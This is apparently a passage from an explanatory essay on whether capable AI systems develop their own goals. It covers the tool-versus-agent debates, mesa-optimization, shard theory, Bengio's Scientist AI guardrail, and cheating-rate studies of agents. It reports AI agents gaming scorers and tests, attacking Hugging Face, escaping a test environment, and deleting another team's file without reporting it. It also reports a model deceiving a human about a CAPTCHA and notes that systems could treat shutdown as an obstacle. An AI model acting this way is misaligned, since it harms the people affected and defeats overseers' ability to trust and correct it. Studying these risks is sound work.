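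Yudkowsky replied that abilities are harder to separate than they look. A system trained to drive red cars superbly would be very close to one that drives blue cars. He thought proving theorems, doing science and manipulating people overlap in a similar way, because each involves searching for steps that lead to a result. Evolution selected humans for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the resulting abilities turned out to be general enough for humans to later build nuclear power plants.

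He was less worried about mathematics. He thought a superhuman theorem prover might well be possible without being an agent, and he would have made building one the top research priority if a machine-checkable proof could save the world. Science seemed to him harder to make safe, because it requires hypotheses about the real world and plans for experiments, and people have to judge the results. OpenAI's mathematics results of October 2026 are weak evidence against him, since he had already allowed for something like them.

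Ngo then proposed a system that only writes down plans for people to carry out. Yudkowsky answered with a thought experiment about a mindless time machine that always produces whatever output leads to the most paperclips. If killing its builders would lead to more paperclips, its output may kill them. A powerful planner also selects plans by their outcomes. Yudkowsky said the danger is in "the work you're trying to do". Whether the planner sends a DNA sequence to a laboratory or a person retypes it in an email makes no obvious difference to safety.

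Ngo offered several ways to weaken the planner:

- **Let it plan only for hypothetical situations.** Yudkowsky agreed that this might be somewhat safer. But if someone described the real world to it as a hypothetical, it would produce the same plans as a dangerous agent. He called it "one line of outer shell command away" from being one.
- **Train it to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating people.** Yudkowsky replied that a system that can design microscopic machines, and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators, is lethal.
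- **Have it give only a short outline.** Yudkowsky noted that a one-line program can safely print "go save the world", but this helps nobody. To find an outline that does help, a system has to work through the details of a complicated world.
- **Train it on tasks lasting hours or days, so that it loses track over a month.** Yudkowsky considered this a sensible precaution but an unreliable one. He recalled a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens, or fragments of words, that went on to handle about 4,000.

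His argument is strongest for plans that people cannot check. People who follow such a plan blindly are carrying out the system's decisions. When people can understand a plan, they can reject it, which is the protection Karnofsky wanted. The time machine shows that selecting plans by a single result is dangerous, but it doesn't show that every useful planner must work that way. A planner could present several options along with their side effects, though it would then face the explanation problems Armstrong described.

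Ngo and Yudkowsky also had different systems in mind. Ngo was thinking of AI somewhat better than the best human scientists, which might help make later systems safe. Yudkowsky wanted to know what could stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, and thought this would take an AI with much greater abilities, such as designing self-replicating machines. Ngo later wrote up his case. He began by noting that narrow AI systems had already solved several of the field's "grand challenges".

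As Shah (2022) summarized it, Yudkowsky's argument is about the simplest way to get plans that would transform the world, which is likely to be the way people find first. Yudkowsky was predicting what AI development will produce, not claiming that a safe planner is impossible. He admitted that he had repeatedly failed to convey his reasons for the prediction, and suspected that people would need to work through exercises to see them. This makes the prediction hard for others to evaluate.

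Scott Alexander reviewed the exchange on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and wrote that Drexler's case for tools had once convinced him but Yudkowsky's reply had "unconvinced" him. He granted that tools had done well for decades. In 1979 the writer Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat the best chess players might give up chess for philosophy, but chess programs became superhuman and still only played chess.

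To explain why this might not last, Alexander imagined GPT-∞, a version of GPT-3 that predicts text infinitely well. Someone could ask it to complete a paper that solves AI alignment, or to describe what a malevolent superhuman agent would do next. To answer the second request correctly, it would need a perfect model of that agent, which someone could then connect to an output device, as Tallinn had warned. Alexander thought this less alarming than many scenarios, since the predictor isn't trying to make that connection. But he thought training might create the connection by accident if acting like the agent scored better than predicting it.

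### Wanting as persistence

Nate Soares, who moderated the dialogue, returned to the argument in 2023, when some people thought that language models had disproved it, since the models of the time showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that they were also bad at long projects, and that these were nearly the same fact. He argued that unforeseen obstacles come up in long projects, so a system can finish one only if it keeps returning to its target instead of taking up a new aim at every obstacle.

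Soares called this persistence "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, and made no claim about feelings. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A system that is good at overcoming obstacles could also treat someone's attempt to switch it off as another obstacle. Soares added that the system's goal need not be the one its developers chose, which is a separate claim about training.

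Critics replied that a long project can have a persistent aim without the model having one. A person could describe each new obstacle to a language model, ask what to do next, and follow the advice. Together they would keep working toward the person's aim, but the model could give equally good advice to the next user, who might have the opposite aim. One critic expected most of the persistence to come from software that repeatedly prompts the model to plan, act and review.

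This suggests that whether a system keeps the same aim when someone gives it a different job is a better test than the length of the task. Agents in 2026 do carry out long projects, so Soares was right that persistence within a task would grow with ability. But a persistent agent could still drop its aim when the task ends. A reviewer of his essay suggested two other ways to avoid the danger. A system might want to finish its task but want even more to act with integrity, as many people do, or developers might manage to build its "wanting" so that it never favours turning on them.

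Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in 2025 in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that training AI to be more effective also makes it more driven, and that longer tasks require more initiative. One of their examples was OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Another was an earlier OpenAI model that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. Both models overcame an obstacle in an unexpected way, as Soares's theory predicts. But both were doing assigned tasks, so the examples provide little evidence of aims that outlast a task.

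### How much goal-directedness is too much?

Economic pressure, training and coherence may all favour goal-directedness, but not necessarily enough of it to cause a disaster. Grace argued in 2022 that nobody had measured how strong these forces are or how much goal-directedness would be dangerous. Customers may not want the most goal-directed systems, since employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She imagined an AI system that tries to make Walmart profitable. It forecasts demand and makes strategic plans, but never generates plans to manipulate everyone's brains, because it wasn't designed to behave like that.

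Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI safety researchers, replied that the danger depends on how hard the job is. They called a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, however it works internally. For an oracle that only gives advice, they applied the term to the oracle and its users together. Preventing all disease requires strange new methods, unlike driving a car across town, because everything people have tried so far has failed. Jenner and Treutlein expected most of these methods to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition would also make jobs harder. An AI system that can win an election by placing advertisements well will need to do more once the other party has a similar system.

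This is a good answer to Grace's point about customers, because customers will want hard things done. But it doesn't measure the forces or the threshold, and Jenner and Treutlein acknowledged relying on "fuzzy intuitions" about which objectives are hard enough to be dangerous. The danger also depends on what achieving the objective involves. Proving a theorem in a new way takes only definitions and lemmas, which don't do anything to people however hard the theorem is, whereas ending disease in a new way would involve laboratories, governments and patients.

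Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argued that the leading defences of the claim that AI systems will seek power do not show that these systems would go as far as permanently disempowering humanity. His example is that money would help him achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it because he also values fairness and the welfare of others.

### Does capability bring coherence?

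Researchers have begun to test whether more capable models are more coherent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) examines the choices that language models make across a wide range of scenarios, and tests whether a single utility function can account for each model's stated preferences. It found that the fit was better for more capable models. The paper concludes that models form their own value systems as they improve, and that adjusting outward behaviour may not be enough to control them.

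The result fits Grace's prediction that inconsistencies will shrink. But a model can rank outcomes consistently without doing anything to bring them about. It might have learned the ranking from human writing, just as someone who has read about chess can say which of two positions is better without wanting to play. The study is therefore stronger evidence of consistency than of goal-directedness.

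Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at what models do when they fail. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would tend to fail in the same way each time, whereas a "hot mess" would fail in a different way on each attempt. To separate the two, the researchers ran models repeatedly and split their errors into bias, which is the consistent part, and variance, which is the random part:

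$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{error due to variance}}{\text{total error}}$$

Suppose the right answer is 100, and a model answers 100 half the time and 120 the other half. Its average answer is 110. Its mean squared error is 200, half from bias (10² = 100) and half from variance (100), so its incoherence is 0.5. A model that always answered 110 would have an incoherence of 0.

In every task and leading model that Hägele and colleagues measured, failures became more incoherent as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size on coherence varied between experiments, and the researchers concluded that making models bigger probably won't eliminate this incoherence.

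This counts against a simple version of Soares's argument, in which a model's behaviour looks more like the pursuit of one fixed target as its tasks get longer. But incoherence measures the share of a model's errors that is random, not how many it makes, so a model could become much more reliable while its few remaining failures became more random. Soares's claim is mainly about the long tasks that models complete, and a measure of how they fail cannot show how steadily they pursue a goal when they succeed. Consistent failure also does not prove that a model has a goal, since a model that misreads a question the same way every time will also score low on incoherence.

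## Does training give AI systems goals nobody chose?

Developers train a neural network rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They choose an objective, such as predicting the next word, and an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until it scores well. The developers know what they rewarded, but they can't easily tell what inside the network produces its behaviour. Training could therefore give goals to a system they intended as a tool, or give an agent goals other than the ones they intended.

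### A search inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known account of how training could produce goals nobody chose. It calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for network settings that score well. A network can score well by running a search of its own, and the paper calls a network that does this a mesa-optimizer. Its objective is whatever happened to work during training, which may not be the objective the developers set.

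Suppose developers train a program to get through mazes and reward it for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so the program earns the same reward whether it learns to seek doors or red things. The developers then put it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. It might go to a blue door, or it might go to a red object. In the second case, it can still navigate mazes well, but it is pursuing a goal the developers didn't intend.

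Something can produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did all the searching. Hubinger and colleagues also described a mesa-optimizer that understands its training well enough to score highly in order to achieve some other goal. Its behaviour in training would look just as its developers hoped.

The paper shows that unintended goals are possible, but not how likely they are. It describes the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers as very poorly understood. According to a footnote, the argument assumes that an internal search will produce a coherent objective, but search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

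### Shards instead of a single goal

In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two AI alignment researchers, proposed a different account, called shard theory. In their view, reward makes whatever computation led to it stronger in similar situations. A baby who tastes juice after reaching for a cup becomes more likely to reach for juice when it is in sight. Many such dispositions, or shards, build up over time, and each is active only in some contexts. The maze program might learn to move toward any red thing in view and to head for the corner where doors usually were, without having a single goal that all its behaviour serves.

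Turner and several colleagues later studied a small network that steered a mouse to a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right corner in training. When they moved the cheese, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending partly on how near the cheese was. Two competing dispositions, or shards, explain this more naturally than a single objective. But the network was tiny, and a system with shards could still be dangerous if one of them favored gaining resources or avoiding correction. If the pressure toward consistency that Grace described is real, a more capable system might also resolve the conflicts between its shards and end up closer to having a single goal.

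Pope and Nora Belrose, a researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks, went further and argued in 2023 that AI is easy to control. Parents and teachers mostly raise decent people without being able to read or adjust a child's brain directly, while developers can read and adjust every number in a network. They expected training to remove any secret plotting, because the parts of the network used for plotting could instead be used to improve its score. They also expected models to learn human values early, since those values appear in nearly everything people write.

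The following year they criticised the argument that unintended goals are likely because so many different goals would produce good behaviour in training. They pointed out that a similar count would predict that neural networks fail on new examples, because far more functions fit only the training examples than fit both the training examples and new ones. In practice, networks usually do well on new examples. Hubinger replied that we should instead count the ways a network could implement each behaviour, giving more weight to the simpler ones. Nobody has done that count for goals, so neither side can use it to show what training will produce.

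The optimists' case depends on developers rewarding the behavior they want. If a model gets a higher score by cheating than by doing the work, the same efficient adjustments will train it to cheat.

### Predictors and the characters they play

Language models complicate both accounts, because pretraining rewards them for predicting text, not for achieving anything. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, a researcher writing as Janus argued that a pretrained model is more like a set of physical laws than a person. On this view, the model has no goals of its own, though the characters it produces may. It can produce a kind doctor or a murderous villain, depending on how the text begins, and favours neither. If the text records a chess game between beginners, the best prediction is often a bad move, and a good predictor will supply it even though it could play better.

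Gwern thought this view greatly understated how much agency language models have. People pursuing goals wrote the training text, so a model that learns to predict them learns to do what agents do. Engineers use the same method, called behavioural cloning, to train robots from recordings of people. He noted that language models could usefully control robots without extra training, and that within weeks of OpenAI opening access to its models in June 2020, somebody had connected one to a command line and tried to make it run on its own. The person he was answering replied that models use tools when given them, but show no drive to change the world. Both could be right about a pretrained model, which may have an agent's skills but take its goals from the prompt.

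Reinforcement learning weakens the argument that the model has no goals. It makes an output more likely if it succeeded, whereas pretraining favors what a person would probably have written. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, described three uses of reinforcement learning in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026). Developers reward models for reasoning their way to answers that a computer can check, for completing tasks with software and other tools, and for behaving in ways that human raters approve of. The rewards stop when training ends, but the system goes on behaving as if they were still coming. It may then show the same character in many contexts, with habits that come from what scored well in training.

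### Two readings of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They did this mostly to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer, though some risked failing their own tasks to help the other agents.

Bengio wrote his essay in response to this and similar incidents, which he traced to implicit goals from both stages of training. In the first, a model learns from human writing, which reflects its authors' goals and often includes themes of self-preservation. In the second, trial and error rewards the model for results such as approval, a vague goal that it can also achieve through flattery or deception. Bengio used "seek" and "try" as shorthand for this mechanism, as people do when they say that a plant seeks sunlight, and his argument doesn't require the model to have inner experience.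 He expected larger models with more training to be better at finding ways to get what training rewarded. He advised predicting their behavior by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do.

Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra rejected this picture in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026). Archer is a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Suhendra studies computer science at Oxford. They described language models as "plot extenders", which continue whatever story the context has started. A person whose plan keeps failing can step back and ask whether it still makes sense. Archer and Suhendra argued that a language model cannot do this, and that tools, a body or the ability to learn from outcomes would not by themselves change that. They concluded that behaviour that looks like rebellion shows the limit of the models' intelligence, because a truly general intelligence would question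 an absurd command.

Both readings fit the attempt to fool the scorer, since training had rewarded high scores and stories often feature a player trying to beat the judge. The agents that risked their own tasks are harder to explain as simple reward-seekers. Bengio argued that agents cooperate when their goals overlap, but an agent that gives up its own chance of success to help a group is acting more like people in stories about teams. This behavior is still compatible with his account, since he thinks models also learn goals by imitation.

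If a model only extends plots, a new context should redirect it fairly easily, whereas goals from training should show up across many contexts. Archer and Suhendra's reading is still not very reassuring. A system that cannot question a harmful plan will keep following it, and they accept that such systems pose risks. A more general intelligence might also carry on, even if it understood that its users would object.

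### Whether today's agents have goals of their own

Other skeptics accept that AI systems act, but deny that the goals belong to the systems. In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) distinguish "agentic" systems, which get their competence from workflows that engineers build around a model, from "agentive" ones, whose goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning all arise internally. The paper places today's coding agents and "AI co-scientists" in the agentic group. *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) sets a stricter standard, reserving full autonomy for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which so far means living things.

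These distinctions help determine whether an aim outlasts a task. If the goal is in the prompt and the surrounding software, people can change it by editing text. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) proposes a demanding standard for true agency, which requires an objective inside the model that persists when prompts and test conditions change. This standard does not require intelligence, since a lasting internal state organizes even a bacterium's behavior. A model that met the standard could hide a harmful aim throughout its testing.

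No public evidence shows that the agents in the Hugging Face incident met this standard. But they did pursue something nobody had assigned, and an attack does the same damage whether its goal comes from the model or from the setup around it. The skeptics are also describing current systems, not a permanent limit. Xing and colleagues propose a design that would give a machine the internal goals they say today's agents lack.

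### How much cheating varies between models

If training produces these habits, different training should produce different amounts of them. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing such a comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It reports how often agents using each of 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary as cheating. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

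| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Every model faced the same scenarios, so the spread in their cheating rates is good evidence that making agents capable doesn't inevitably make them cheat often. One of the most capable models available cheated least often. The two Google models' rates also differ enormously, so the developer doesn't fully explain the spread.

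We can't tell from the tracker which part of training made the difference, because the models differ in size, data and much else. We also can't tell whether a model has learned to work honestly or only to behave well when a situation resembles a test. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which stops developers from training on them directly, but a model might still recognize the general type. A low rate on ordinary tasks also may not hold on very hard ones. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* found that agents facing an impossible task often cheated even when the prompt forbade it. GPT-5-mini did so consistently, but Llama 4 Maverick rarely did.

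A model's behavior depends on its instructions as well as its training. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Strict rules with a warning of automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, which fits the plot-extender reading. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and telling four models not to cheat made them cheat more.

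Cheating need not come from a goal. *Why Do Models Task Game?* found that models that cheat more also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. When models misreported their work, their written reasoning often contained no plan to deceive. A general habit of producing whatever looks like success would explain both the cheating and the made-up answers.

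Experiments that alter training give better evidence about what causes a model's behavior than comparisons of finished products do. In August 2026 Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported. This supports Bengio's claim that models can learn more from rewards than developers intend. It also gives developers a reason to fix flawed tests before using them to train models.

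### Scientist AI

Bengio's remedy is to train a system that predicts and has no stake in what happens. He first proposed this design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and founded a nonprofit in Montreal, LawZero, to build it. A fuller account appeared the next year from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The system would work in four steps:

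1. Software sorts the training data into facts and claims. Measurements and proofs count as facts, but most text becomes a record that somebody said something. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's statement that its product is safe is evidence only that the company said so.
2. A part called the Explainer proposes theories that would account for the data. For every recorded claim, one of the candidate explanations must be that the claim is true.
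3. A part called the Predictor estimates how probable each theory is, and uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities. It tries to match the answer that ideal reasoning from the same evidence would give.
4. Before the system releases an answer, or before an agent that it supervises takes an action, the Predictor estimates the chance of serious harm. If going ahead would raise the odds of harm too far above the odds of holding back, a guardrail blocks it.

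The first step addresses imitation. An ordinary language model learns to continue a speech about wanting to survive, whereas the Predictor would learn to explain why somebody gave the speech. To address reward, the designers use what they call consequence invariance, which means they keep the training data fixed and never favour a version of the Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. The Predictor also picks no actions, unlike Christiano's approval-directed agent, which picks actions by how its overseer would rate them.

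Bengio and colleagues proved a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one likely to cause serious harm even behind the guardrail:

$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R$$

$R$ comes from grouping all possible Predictors by how well they score in training, before training has favoured any of them. It is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C$ is the most that training could multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

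Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because a catastrophe would require the Predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. They expect $C$ to be small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. Both expectations rest on arguments, not measurements, and the limit is only as reliable as the values assumed for $R$ and $C$. Belrose and Pope's warning about counting applies here too, since a rare kind of network can become common if training happens to favour it. Bengio and colleagues include $C$ for this reason, but nobody can yet measure it for a real system.

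They also concede that a Predictor might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, and that an internal optimizer could hide in those beliefs. They reply that the optimizer would have to make consistently wrong predictions to do serious harm, which would lower its training score. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

### Can a predictor stay a predictor, and keep up?

Tallinn's objection to Karnofsky, that a trivial program can turn a predictor into an agent, applies fully to Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues accept this and state that their guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor inside an agent. In their design, any agency would come from separate code that people can inspect, and the guardrail would check each action. That would be better than an agent whose goals are hidden in its network. But somebody with a copy of the Predictor could write different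 code and leave out the guardrail. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the safety case does not cover larger agents built on the Predictor and LawZero is now researching such agents.

So the design can prevent danger from goals that training creates by accident, but not from goals that people add on purpose.

The other objection is that Scientist AI may never become as capable as agents. It is trained without the rewards for real-world results that developers use to make agents competent, and it learns from a fixed set of data, whereas Gwern's agents choose what to learn from. Bengio has suggested that agents built on Scientist AI might be more capable than ordinary agents because they would reason better. Not everyone accepts this, as the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast noted when introducing his interview with Bengio, and only a working system could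 settle the question.

By late 2026 LawZero had not publicly shown a working product. It had raised $40 million and published the safety case, overviews of the design and some experiments on existing language models. The safety case lists requirements for the software that sorts facts from claims, but includes no finished method for meeting them. LawZero (2026) announced that in July the chip company NVIDIA donated computing power to train and test the main components. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

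The first product will be a guardrail for other companies' agents, which partly avoids the second objection. A company could keep its agents and add the Predictor as a check, so the Predictor would not have to do the agents' work. But it would still have to evaluate that work well enough to detect harm. It may be unable to do this when an agent designs a new molecule or a new attack on a computer network, and a guardrail that blocks everything it can't evaluate would stop the agent from doing much of what its users bought it for.
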